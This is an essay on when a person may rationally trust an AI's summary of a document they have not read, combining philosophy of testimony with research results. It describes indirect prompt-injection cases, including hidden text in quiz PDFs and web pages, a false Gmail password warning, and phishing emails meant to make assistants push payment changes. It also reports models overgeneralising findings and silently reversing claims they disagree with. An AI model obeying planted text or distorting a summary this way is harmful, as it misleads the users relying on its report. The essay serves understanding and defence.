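# When is it rational to rely on an AI's report of a document you have not read?

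## What it is to rely on a report of an unread document

People now routinely ask an AI system what a paper, email, contract or web page says, and act on the answer without opening the document. For example, a householder asks an AI assistant what the council charges for bin collections, because the council's web page is long. The assistant answers that the subscription costs £52 a year, plus £40 for a second bin. The householder sets aside £92 without opening the page.

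The council is the *author*, meaning whoever wrote the document or controls its content. The AI system's *report* is whatever it tells someone about the content of a document, usually a summary or an answer to a question. The householder is the *reader*, meaning the person who reads the report and relies on it without having read the document.

Sometimes a third party has also altered the document. Strangers can post comments on a web page or change a shared file. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks that required only editing a Wikipedia article to add text addressed to any AI that visited it. Authors can also plant such text in their own documents.

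### Faithful and true

The £52 answer can go wrong if the assistant misreports the page or if the page gives the wrong fee. A report is *faithful* if it gives what the document says, whether or not the document is true. Suppose the council raised the fee to £58 and forgot to update the page. Then "£52" is a faithful report of a false document. If the assistant had instead found £58 elsewhere and attributed it to the page, its report would have been unfaithful, even though the householder got the right fee.

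The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses the step a hearer takes from "S said that p" to "p". Someone who relies on an AI's report of a document takes two such steps. The householder goes from "the assistant reported that the page gives the fee as £52" to "the page gives the fee as £52", which depends on the report being faithful, and from there to "the fee is £52", which depends on the page being true.

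Relying on an AI's report of an unread document can take two steps. The first is judging whether the document says what the AI reports, and the second is judging whether to believe the document. AI creates new difficulties mainly in the first step. It changes the second rather little, and people were judging whether to believe councils, newspapers and scientific papers long before there were language models. Often only the first step matters. A lawyer who asks what the other side's brief argues does not yet want to know whether the argument is sound. With a contract, the second step nearly disappears, because the clause that states a fee also makes it payable.

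### How a language model reads a document

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and builds an answer by predicting one token after another from the text so far. When the householder asks about the bins, software combines the developer's standing instructions, the householder's question and the text of the web page into a single sequence for the model. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and material to work on. It has to infer from context which words are a request and which are only there to be read.

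Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compared this to the old telephone network, where voices and the commands that operated the switches travelled on the same channel, so whistling into the phone could operate a switch. Engineers ended that in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to prevent by specifying in advance which part of a query is a command. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the weakness in language models so completely.

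A model first turns each token into an *embedding* *e*, a list of numbers that stands for the token in all later calculation. In a conventional model, a given word gets the same *e* whether it occurs in the user's request or in the document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying a fixed rotation *R* to the embedding of every document token, so that a word enters the model as *e* in a request and as *Re* in a document. The word's representation then differs between the two roles from the first layer onward.

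The rotation cut the average success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions planted in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one. Zverev and colleagues used small open models without safety training, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial assistants. But the attacks still often worked on the conventional models in the comparison, even though those models had special markers around the document and a prompt explaining which part was which. The rotation also requires the software to have identified the document text beforehand.

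### What the page shows and what the software reads

What enters the stream depends on how software opens the file. A PDF can hold a picture of each page and, separately, a layer of text for machines to search and copy. The two usually match. Schlegel, in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a judge's account written for other lawyers, gives innocent reasons why they may differ. In a scanned filing, the text layer often comes from character-recognition software, which can make mistakes. A failed redaction puts a black bar over a name on the page but leaves the name in the file. Schlegel worries that a court's software and its judge could read different documents.

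What the model receives depends on the AI company and the file type. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that the company's system converts every page of a PDF into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside. OpenAI's *File inputs*, which covers the company's interface for developers, describes the same treatment for PDFs, but says that the system extracts only text from Word files and presentations, leaving out embedded pictures and charts. The system takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet.

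A model may receive words that no person would see, or fail to receive a chart that any person would notice at once. If the main finding of a Word document is in such a chart, a summary can miss it even though nobody has tampered with the document.

People can also exploit the gap by putting a *hidden instruction* in a document. This is text addressed to an AI and unseen by people, meant to change what the AI reports or does. Security researchers call the attack *indirect prompt injection*. The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, credits Kai Greshake and five co-authors with describing the indirect form in February 2023.

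### Howard's quiz

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 which shows that hidden text can alter a piece of work without attracting notice. Howard made two PDF versions of an Algebra II quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second file also held text that software could extract but a person looking at the page could not see. This text included a sixth problem (an ordinary quadratic equation), a request that the AI identify itself, another request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*.

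Howard gave each file to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session. Howard asked for a complete worked answer sheet and did not mention hidden text. Both assistants solved only the five problems and the challenge when given the clean quiz. When given the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem correctly.

They did not follow the other hidden requests, and neither answer sheet contained the film quotation, a signature or a statement of identity. Both assistants disclosed the extra item. Claude noted on its sheet that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the answer for completeness. Codex included a similar note, stated that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content and not as instructions, and then gave the solution to the sixth problem.

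Howard ran each model once on each version, so the result gives no failure rate. But it shows that hidden text can change a report without introducing an error that checking the algebra would catch. Both assistants ignored the hidden text that looked like orders to an AI. They probably accepted the sixth problem because it looked like more of the work they already had.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, got a more reassuring result from a test in September. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, with the £52 subscription from the opening example, and hid six instructions in it. One was to tell the reader that the subscription was free. Four of the six, including that one, reached the model as ordinary page text. Saxton asked about the bins by three different routes. Each time, the assistant gave the fee as £52, listed the four instructions as untrusted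 text and did not follow them.

The two tests may have had different results because a demand to misstate a fee contradicts the page and reads like an order, while one more algebra problem doesn't contradict anything. The tests also used different systems and only a handful of runs. Saxton called a model's refusal "a behaviour, not a control" and did not count the good result as protection, since the next page will be worded differently.

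The sixth problem also raises the question of what counts as the document's content when the page and the text layer disagree. The sensible standard is what a person would find on opening and reading the document, since the report takes the place of that reading. By this standard the quiz has five problems, and an answer sheet with six is unfaithful unless it discloses the extra one. Both answer sheets disclosed it in their notes, which helps a teacher who reads the notes but not one who only copies the answers. The standard is less clear for people who use assistive software, because their software may give them the text layer.

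### How an AI differs from a colleague

Suppose the householder had asked a colleague about the bins instead. The colleague might skim, misremember the fee or miss the line about second bins, and an AI can fail in similar ways. But the colleague would see the same page the householder would have seen, so hidden text would have no effect. If the page included a visible instruction for readers to describe the service as free, the colleague would just find it odd and would probably mention it in the answer.

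Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, give the example of a drive-through worker whose customer orders a meal and also asks for the contents of the till. The worker readily refuses, knowing who is asking and what the job allows. Schneier and Raghavan argue that a language model has a weaker grasp of who is speaking and in what role, because it receives all of that as undifferentiated text. The words an AI is reporting on can therefore also change how it writes the report, which mostly doesn't happen when a colleague reports on a document.

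The qualifier "mostly" is needed because documents can sway people too. A glossy brochure can lead a colleague to summarise it more favourably than it deserves. OpenAI holds that the most effective attacks on AI systems now resemble confidence tricks played on people, and likens an AI agent to a customer-service worker whom outsiders keep trying to mislead. The comparison is fair about susceptibility but leaves out concealment. The householder can pick up the brochure and see what swayed the colleague, whereas a hidden instruction doesn't appear on the displayed page.

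Schneier and Raghavan's further claim, made in January 2026, that models are far more gullible than people is already out of date. Willison (2026) relayed the result of a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, a GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of the attacks delivered directly in chat.

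The householder can conclude little from either figure. The failure rate in OpenAI's tests was higher when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is how a document reaches the model. Leaking a secret is also a flagrant act, and a model can be very good at refusing to do it and still let a hidden sentence slant a summary or lengthen a list.

### Terms from the philosophy of testimony

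The question of when to believe what one is told is much older than AI, and its vocabulary carries over with small adjustments.

*Testimony* is telling someone something, considered as a source of knowledge for the person told. It includes a friend's remark about last night's match as well as evidence given in court. Whether it includes an AI's output is disputed. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) denies that language models qualify as testifiers, while *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adapts the standards for trustworthy testimony to language models without attributing beliefs or intentions to them.

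*Reductionism* is the view that believing testimony is justified only by other evidence that the source is reliable, and that this evidence must not ultimately rest on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view to David Hume. A reductionist householder would want something like a record of past answers that matched the page when checked.

*Anti-reductionism*, which the encyclopedia calls non-reductionism and traces to Thomas Reid, is the view that one may believe testimony unless there is reason not to. If this view extends to AI reports, the householder may accept the £52 without a track record, as long as there is no reason to doubt it.

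Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* defines a *defeater* as a consideration that weakens or removes the justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a bowl labelled "sugar" that turns out, at the first sip of coffee, to hold salt. John Pollock, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes, distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the belief false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. A council bill for £58 would rebut the householder's belief that the fee is £52. Discovering hidden text in the page would undercut the assistant's report of the fee, even if £52 were correct.

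*Calibrated trust* is confidence that matches how often reports of that kind are right. If the householder is 90% confident in each of a hundred such answers, about ninety should be correct. The idea owes much to Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which made the aim of design appropriate reliance rather than more trust. Confidence has to match accuracy separately for each kind of report, because an assistant that is nearly always right about a fee printed at the top of a page may do much worse on the exceptions at the bottom.

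## A research paper nobody has tampered with: should trust be the default or be earned?

A parent whose teenager has type 2 diabetes hears about a trial of the drug dulaglutide and asks an AI what the paper found. The AI answers that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. Nobody has hidden anything in the paper or wants to deceive the parent.

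The claim about dulaglutide came from LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared it with the conclusion of the paper the model was summarizing, which was narrower. A weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. The AI added the word "safe" and turned a comparison with a placebo into a general fact about the drug. It also left out the 26-week duration, which matters to a parent thinking about years of treatment.

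Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about whether the parent may believe the summary without first having evidence that the AI is reliable. How much their disagreement matters depends on how often such summaries are inaccurate.

### How often AI summaries overstate a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals such as the *Lancet*, and 100 full medical articles. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of these texts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to models current in March 2025, such as ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

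They then classed the conclusions in each text as restricted or generalised. A generalised conclusion describes a whole category without giving a number ("parental warmth is protective"), puts a past result in the present tense, or recommends an action.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for summaries of the same abstracts, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. None of the Claude models had a rate significantly different from that of the original abstracts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion.

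The AI summaries of full articles could be compared with short summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly more general than the papers themselves, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones. The experts were writing for other doctors, though, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might exaggerate more than these experts did.

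The measure is strict. One DeepSeek summary counted as an overgeneralisation because it reported that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, where the abstract had "was associated". Few readers would act differently because of that. So the 65% for ChatGPT-4o doesn't measure how many summaries would mislead someone in practice. The study doesn't give that figure, though the dulaglutide summary shows that some would.

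A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2026), asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate one-sentence research conclusions. Laypeople rated bare statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as applying more widely than most scientists did, and the models' ratings were higher still. The study didn't test how the models summarise, but it suggests that an AI could copy a sentence from an abstract word for word and still leave a lay reader believing a broader claim than the scientists meant to make.

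### Added, distorted and omitted content

The models in the 2025 study are now old. Later measurements are harder to sum up, partly because they count different things. A summary can add content that is not in the paper, distort what the paper says, or omit content that the reader needed.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters thought the human summaries were more faithful and more informative. But for one of the study's five collections, which pairs research papers with news articles that explain them to the public, the result depended on the method of checking. When automatic fact-checkers could consult only the paper, all five models scored higher (0.72 to 0.75 out of 1) than the human articles (0.69). The human writers had often added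 true background that was not in the paper, and the articles' scores recovered once the checkers could search the web.

A summary's faithfulness should be checked against the paper alone. On this measure, models from early 2026 summarized research papers more faithfully than human science writers did, but their summaries of novels, news, recorded talks and EU law were less faithful than the human ones.

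Liu and colleagues also had each model write an abstract for the team's own unpublished paper, and found eight errors across the five abstracts, with at least one in each. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as the closest to human performance. Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven. Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, attributed a range of scores to a specific fact-checking method, which the paper never does. By my count, their list contains six distortions and two additions.

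One paper isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and this one contained many names and numbers. But none of the eight sentences would seem odd to someone who hadn't read the paper.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on specific questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 answers, although that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano gave seven faulty answers. The models also left things out, and they tended to omit the same things. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most.

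*Faithful by Design* (2026) found much more invented material in summaries of clinical trials written for different audiences. On a scale from one to three, where three is fully faithful, the summaries averaged 2.73 for their handling of statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. A single annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The task probably explains the contrast with the 75 clean answers. A specific question leaves little room for additions, while a summary for patients invites explanation that the paper may not contain.

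Omissions are the hardest of these faults for a reader to catch. The parent could search the paper for the word "safe" and find that it isn't in the conclusion, but wouldn't know to search for the 26 weeks. Every summary has to leave things out, so whether an omission is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Being right once and being right every time

Most of these figures are averages from one attempt at each text. The parent gets one answer, and might get a different one tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes in 18 models, including the newest. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four whose questions differ only in details such as names or the order of clauses. Each model answered every question six times.

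The ordinary score is the share of answers that are right. The stricter score is the probability that four randomly picked answers to each of the four questions in a group are all right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times out of six. Its ordinary score on that question is 83%. Only five of the fifteen ways to pick four of those six answers leave out the wrong one, so its strict score on the question is 33%. Multiplying the strict scores of the four questions gives the score for the group.

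The best five models got 96% to 98% on the ordinary score, which counts single answers, and averaged 85.8% on the strict score, which requires every answer to be right. Gaps between models were wider on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the ordinary score and 29.4 points behind on the strict one.

Kelly and colleagues did not test summarising, and they kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the 85.8% figure does not measure how reliable a summary is. But a good average can hide two different problems in summaries too. About half of the shortfall in the study came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. If the parent checks one summary and finds it faithful, they can rely on that summary, but they learn less about the next one, even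 for a very similar paper.

The test also suggests that what people find hard is a poor guide to where an AI will fail. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did some of their worst work on counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. So the parent can't safely assume that an AI able to follow a trial's statistics can also read its bar chart.

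### Trust that has to be earned

In section X of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that we believe witnesses because we have usually found that the facts match their reports. He saw no connection between testimony and truth that we could know without experience, so he thought a sensible person believes a witness as firmly as past experience warrants.

On this view, a parent who had compared many AI summaries with the papers could rely on the next summary as far as those comparisons justified. Without any such comparisons, the parent would have no reason to believe the sentence about dulaglutide, however well written it was.

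The standard objection, which C. A. J. Coady pressed in *Testimony* (1992), is that nobody has enough first-hand evidence to justify trusting testimony. When Hume appeals to what "we" have observed, he could mean what each person has observed individually or what people have observed collectively. Each person has checked only a tiny fraction of what others have told them about history, medicine or geography. People collectively have observed far more, but each person knows about the others' observations only through testimony, so using them to justify trusting testimony is circular.

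Elizabeth Fricker replied in "Against Gullibility" (1994) by defending a less demanding view, *local* reductionism. It requires only evidence that this speaker is reliable about this subject on this occasion, whereas *global* reductionism requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. She also doubted that testimony in general is a useful category, since it includes such different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of friends who are excellent guides to their own taste in music but poor guides to politics.

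Fricker's point applies even more strongly to AI. The same kind of system can handle statistics well and also invent unsupported claims, so the question of whether AI reports are reliable has no useful answer. The parent's local question would be something like "Does this AI report the scope of medical findings correctly when a layperson asks for a summary?"

Critics think even local reductionism is too demanding. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without any evidence that their parents are reliable, and a traveller in a strange city seems justified in believing a passer-by's directions to the hotel. Fricker answered the first case by exempting children who are still developing. Tim Kenyon answered the second by arguing that a hearer who knows nothing about the speaker can still have evidence from the context. The traveller might know, for example, that people rarely have a reason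 to lie about where a hotel is.

An adult using an AI for the first time is somewhat like the traveller, but has weaker evidence from the context. The traveller has reason to think that the passer-by, who lives in the city, has walked past the hotel. The parent has no comparable experience of what goes wrong when a language model summarises a trial. Most of what a new user knows about AI comes from other people, including the companies that sell it.

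### Trust by default

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Thomas Reid argued against Hume that trust in testimony comes before experience. He thought nature has given people two dispositions that fit each other: the *principle of veracity*, a tendency to speak the truth and use words to convey what we really think, and the *principle of credulity*, a tendency to believe what others tell us. His evidence was that small children believe almost anything and learn caution from experience. If belief in testimony grew out of experience, he argued, they would be the most sceptical people of all.

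Coady offered a different argument, in which he imagined Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. Nobody could learn their language, because people learn what a word means by hearing others use it when it applies. If so, a community that has a shared language must contain a good deal of accurate testimony.

Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) starts with how someone working through a long proof relies on memory to carry the earlier steps forward. Memory preserves those steps without adding evidence for them, and the person may rely on it unless something suggests a mistake. Burge thought that conversation does something similar between people. If we can understand a message, that is a sign that it comes from a rational source, or from something that serves reason, and part of reason's purpose is to find and present truths. So when we understand something that someone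 presents as true, we are entitled to accept it unless we have stronger reasons not to.

The standard objection to all such views is that they license gullibility. A reader who knows nothing about an anonymous blogger has no particular reason to doubt the blog, so these views seem to let the reader believe it. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that appears to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to think this false, but believing it would be irrational, because the finder has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction or use these words as we do.

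Anti-reductionists can answer that the right to believe lapses as soon as there is a defeater, and that most adults already have one for anonymous blogs. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson add that a hearer must stay alert to defeaters, not merely lack them. These answers work fairly well for the blog but less well for the notebook, because its finder knows too little to recognise a warning sign.

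### Whether the default extends to a machine

Reid's argument depends on speakers having beliefs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models have none. On their account, nothing inside a model separates true continuations of a text from false ones. If they are right, a model can't have Reid's principle of veracity. But their argument is about how models work and doesn't imply any particular error rate, so a model without beliefs could still be very good at reporting what a paper says.

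A defender of Reid could argue that although nature did not make AI systems truthful, companies train them to be accurate, and perhaps that has the same effect. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents and asked models to summarise them. Each document presented a claim as the finding of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made a conflicting claim.

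Every model with the usual training was less faithful to documents it disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. Zahraei and colleagues also tested versions of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, saved at different stages of training. The gap in faithfulness was 4.2 percentage points after the model had learned from example answers, and 31.2 points after it then learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

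The documents were artificial, and many of their claims were false or harmful, so some resistance from the models was intended. But the experiment shows that training a model to be accurate about the world, or to avoid spreading harmful claims, can make it less faithful to a document. Peters and Chin-Yee suspected that a similar process causes overgeneralisation. If the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, models will learn to write them. Reid's two principles fit together because speakers generally try to say what they think, but training pushes a model towards several goals, and reporting exactly what a paper says is only one of them.

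People also have social reasons to be truthful. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, argue that we can expect honesty from one another because people who deceive lose their good name. They conclude that "we can rely on machines, but we cannot trust them". An AI company also has a reputation to lose, but an error damages that reputation only if somebody notices it, and people who rely on summaries to avoid reading the papers will miss most of the errors.

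Coady's argument doesn't apply to AI either. An AI learns its language from people. Even if every summary it wrote were wrong, its words would keep their usual meanings, because people would go on using them correctly. So sharing a language with an AI is no evidence that its summaries are accurate.

Burge's argument has the best chance of justifying default trust, since it allows for things that serve reason without being rational themselves. Burge later extended it to computers that produce mathematical proofs. Its weak point is the inference that an understandable message has a rational source. For most of history, anyone who could write a clear paragraph about a drug trial also understood something about the trial. A language model can write an equally clear paragraph whether or not it is faithful to the paper, so clarity is much weaker evidence than it was. Burge's comparison with memory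 also limits the entitlement to sources that preserve content, which the dulaglutide summary failed to do.

So the traditional grounds for trusting people by default give little support to trusting AI summaries by default. An anti-reductionist could instead argue that AI systems are reliable, and that this is enough. The best systems may be reliable enough for many purposes. But this argument makes default trust depend on measurements of reliability, which is close to what the reductionist wanted.

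### Whether a reader can gather the evidence

Reductionists can defend their view more easily for AI reports than for most testimony. A reader who has the paper can check whether a summary is faithful in perhaps half an hour, whereas checking what a historian says about a battle may take an archive and years of training. Abstracts are usually free and take a minute or two to read, and the parent could have found the 26 weeks in the dulaglutide abstract alone. Coady's complaint that people can't check most of what others tell them is therefore much weaker when the question is only what a document says.

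Someone who reads every paper to check its summary doesn't need the summaries, so a sensible reader checks a sample. Finding rare errors takes a large sample. If the error rate could still be 4% after 75 answers with no mistakes, the five or ten that an ordinary person might check can reveal only frequent mistakes. The person also has to recognise any mistake in the sample. Laypeople tend to read general statements broadly, so a parent could compare the summary with the abstract and not notice that one claims more than the other.

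The AI can also change. After Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions, but before they ran their final test, Google withdrew one of their models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. A reader who had kept a careful record of the old model's summaries would have had to work out how much of it applied to the new one. This problem rarely arises with people, because their abilities don't usually change suddenly.

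Published measurements could fill the gap, but they are themselves testimony, and a reductionist's evidence must not ultimately rest on testimony. The parent could perhaps meet this requirement by tracing trust in a journal back to personal experience of medicine that worked, though the chain of reasoning would be long and rather weak. The problem is worse if the parent learns about the measurements from an AI. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries from six of the ten models they tested were significantly more general than the original abstracts, and an AI could easily summarise this finding as "AI models overgeneralise".

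A strict reductionist would conclude that few people may rely on AI summaries of research. A moderate one would accept a few personal checks, together with published results from sources the reader has some independent reason to trust. The moderate version seems more sensible, because the strict version would also rule out most of what people believe about medicine after talking to a doctor.

### Judging by kind of claim

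Lackey's own view, in "It Takes Two to Tango" (2006), is that the hearer and the speaker must each meet a condition. The hearer needs some reason to rely on the speaker, but it only has to be good enough to make reliance not irrational. The speaker's statements have to be reliable in fact, whatever the speaker believes. In one of Lackey's examples, a teacher who rejects evolution still teaches it accurately, and the pupils gain knowledge from the lessons. Because the speaker's condition concerns statements, the view is easy to apply to an AI, whether or not AIs have beliefs.

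Lackey's view also has an uncomfortable result. If two parents had the same modest experience of AI summaries, but one used LLaMA 3.3 70B and the other used a system that reports scope accurately, only the second would be justified in believing what the summary says about scope, and neither could tell which parent they were. Lackey can reply that knowledge usually works this way, since someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may not have been careless but still doesn't know the time. When the decision is about a child's medicine, though, being unable to tell whether the system is reliable is a reason to look for more evidence than the view requires.

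Whether these views let the parent believe the summary therefore depends on what the parent knows. If the parent has no experience of AI summaries, Hume and Fricker would not let them believe this one, but a default right to trust would, if it extended to machines. The views differ much less once the parent has used the system for a while and heard about overgeneralisation. For an anti-reductionist, the findings of Peters and Chin-Yee are an undercutting defeater for sweeping statements in AI summaries. They weaken the summary as evidence that the paper found dulaglutide effective in general, without showing that the drug is ineffective. For a reductionist, the findings are part of the system's record. On Lackey's view, they cast doubt on whether the AI is doing its part. The findings give the parent little reason to doubt that the trial was about dulaglutide, or that the participants were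 young people with type 2 diabetes.

We therefore have to judge an AI's reliability separately for each kind of claim. A kind should be narrow enough that its claims tend to go wrong for the same reasons, and broad enough for someone to have checked a fair number of them. "Things this AI says" is too broad because it averages plain figures together with invented explanations, while "what this AI says about 26-week trials of dulaglutide" is so narrow that nobody will ever have a record for it.

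An AI's statements about what a paper studied, and figures it repeats from the text, seem to be among the safer ones to rely on, although a figure that will decide a dose is worth looking up. Statements about how far a finding extends are less safe. Liu and colleagues also found more errors where a claim required reasoning or combining information. Anything that comes from a chart deserves extra caution, because the models in Kelly and colleagues' test did poorly with images.

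The parent can spot some of these kinds of error in the summary itself. "Effective and safe" may well be an overstatement, because it is in the present tense and has no number attached. The parent can also ask the AI what the drug was compared with, for how long, at what dose and in whom. Specific questions like these worked better in the studies above, though the models and papers were different.

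Some risky claims can be recognised only by reading the paper. Suppose a trial finds that a widely recommended treatment does not work, and an AI reports that it works. To someone who hasn't read the paper, this looks like an ordinary summary of an unsurprising trial. Zahraei and colleagues found that the risk of such reversals varies greatly between models. On health, science and social topics, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 46.9% of the claims it disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 1.3% and refused to summarise 46.6%, which is unhelpful but at least lets the reader know to check the paper. A parent who needs to know whether a paper contradicts the usual advice can't tell from the summary, and should read the abstract.

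## An email summary that carries a false warning: can a reader notice manipulation?

Nobody was trying to mislead the parent who asked about dulaglutide. Someone reading email can't assume the same, because anyone can send it and some senders are criminals.

In July 2025 a security researcher showed that a stranger's email could put a false warning into the summary that Google's AI, Gemini, writes for Gmail users at work. Figueroa (2025) described the demonstration in *Phishing For Gemini*, written for 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding security flaws in AI products. The email looked ordinary and had no links or attachments, so spam filters treated it as harmless. It also contained an instruction that appeared on the screen as blank space. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini ended it with what looked like a warning from Google that the recipient's Gmail password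 was no longer safe. The warning gave a phone number to call, which in a real attack would have connected the recipient to a criminal.

IT Brew's *In summary* quotes a Google spokesperson who called defence against such attacks a "continued priority" and had not yet seen criminals use this method. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google says it keeps a growing collection of malicious instructions and trains its models not to respond to them, and that Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries. Removing links would not have stopped this warning, which relied on a phone number.

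Five days after Figueroa's account appeared, Kev Breen of the security company Immersive showed that the trick still worked, but this time the summary began by mentioning "a hidden warning in the signature". An expert would recognise that as evidence of tampering, but other people might think Gemini had found a genuine warning that they had nearly missed.

### What criminals have tried

By October 2026, hidden instructions for AI assistants had turned up in real phishing emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports the findings of Barracuda, an email security company. One message looked like internal office correspondence and came from a public-sector address. A person would see an attachment and the password to open it. The hidden text could make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent, so someone who had ignored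 it might go back and open the attachment. In another email, an invoice, the hidden text was meant to add a made-up priority task to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details.

Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, explains that attackers gain by going through the assistant because people have learned to distrust requests in strange emails but may accept the same request when their own assistant recommends it.

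There is much less evidence that this works on readers. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and its examples show what the attackers wanted, not necessarily what any assistant wrote or any recipient did. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June that almost all the attacks of this type they were seeing tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. Their company, Sublime Security, reported in late October on an invoice fraud that also targeted AI agents handling email. Criminals are clearly trying to manipulate assistants, but none of these reports describes a reader who lost money or a password because of a manipulated summary.

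Laboratory tests show that a manipulated summary can be hard to detect. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a test that the security company Forcepoint ran in August 2026 on an email summariser it had deliberately built without protection. The test used two emails that looked almost identical on the screen, but in one of them hidden text made up nearly half of what the model received. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, summarised each email ten times. None of the summaries of the altered email mentioned anything odd. All ten gave a false date and an amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and left out a deadline and a person's name that appeared in every summary of the clean email.

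Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system, so the result doesn't show how often commercial assistants fail. Gibney also used the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, so ten successes out of ten are not much more informative than one. But the summaries in this test contained no sign of manipulation for a reader to notice.

*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in Forcepoint's next study, researchers altered an AI summary by putting forged content into an email thread. None of that content was hidden or read like a command.

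### Fricker's requirement that hearers monitor speakers

Philosophers disagree about how alert a hearer has to be. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls trust by default "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She holds that the hearer must always monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. This monitoring doesn't have to be conscious, provided the hearer would notice any such signs and respond to them.

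Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, retold in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert 2025), shows why the "if" matters. Polyanna thinks so well of people that she believes whatever they tell her. If someone tells her something true and she has no reason to doubt it, she still seems unjustified in believing it, because she would have believed it even if she'd had excellent reasons for doubt.

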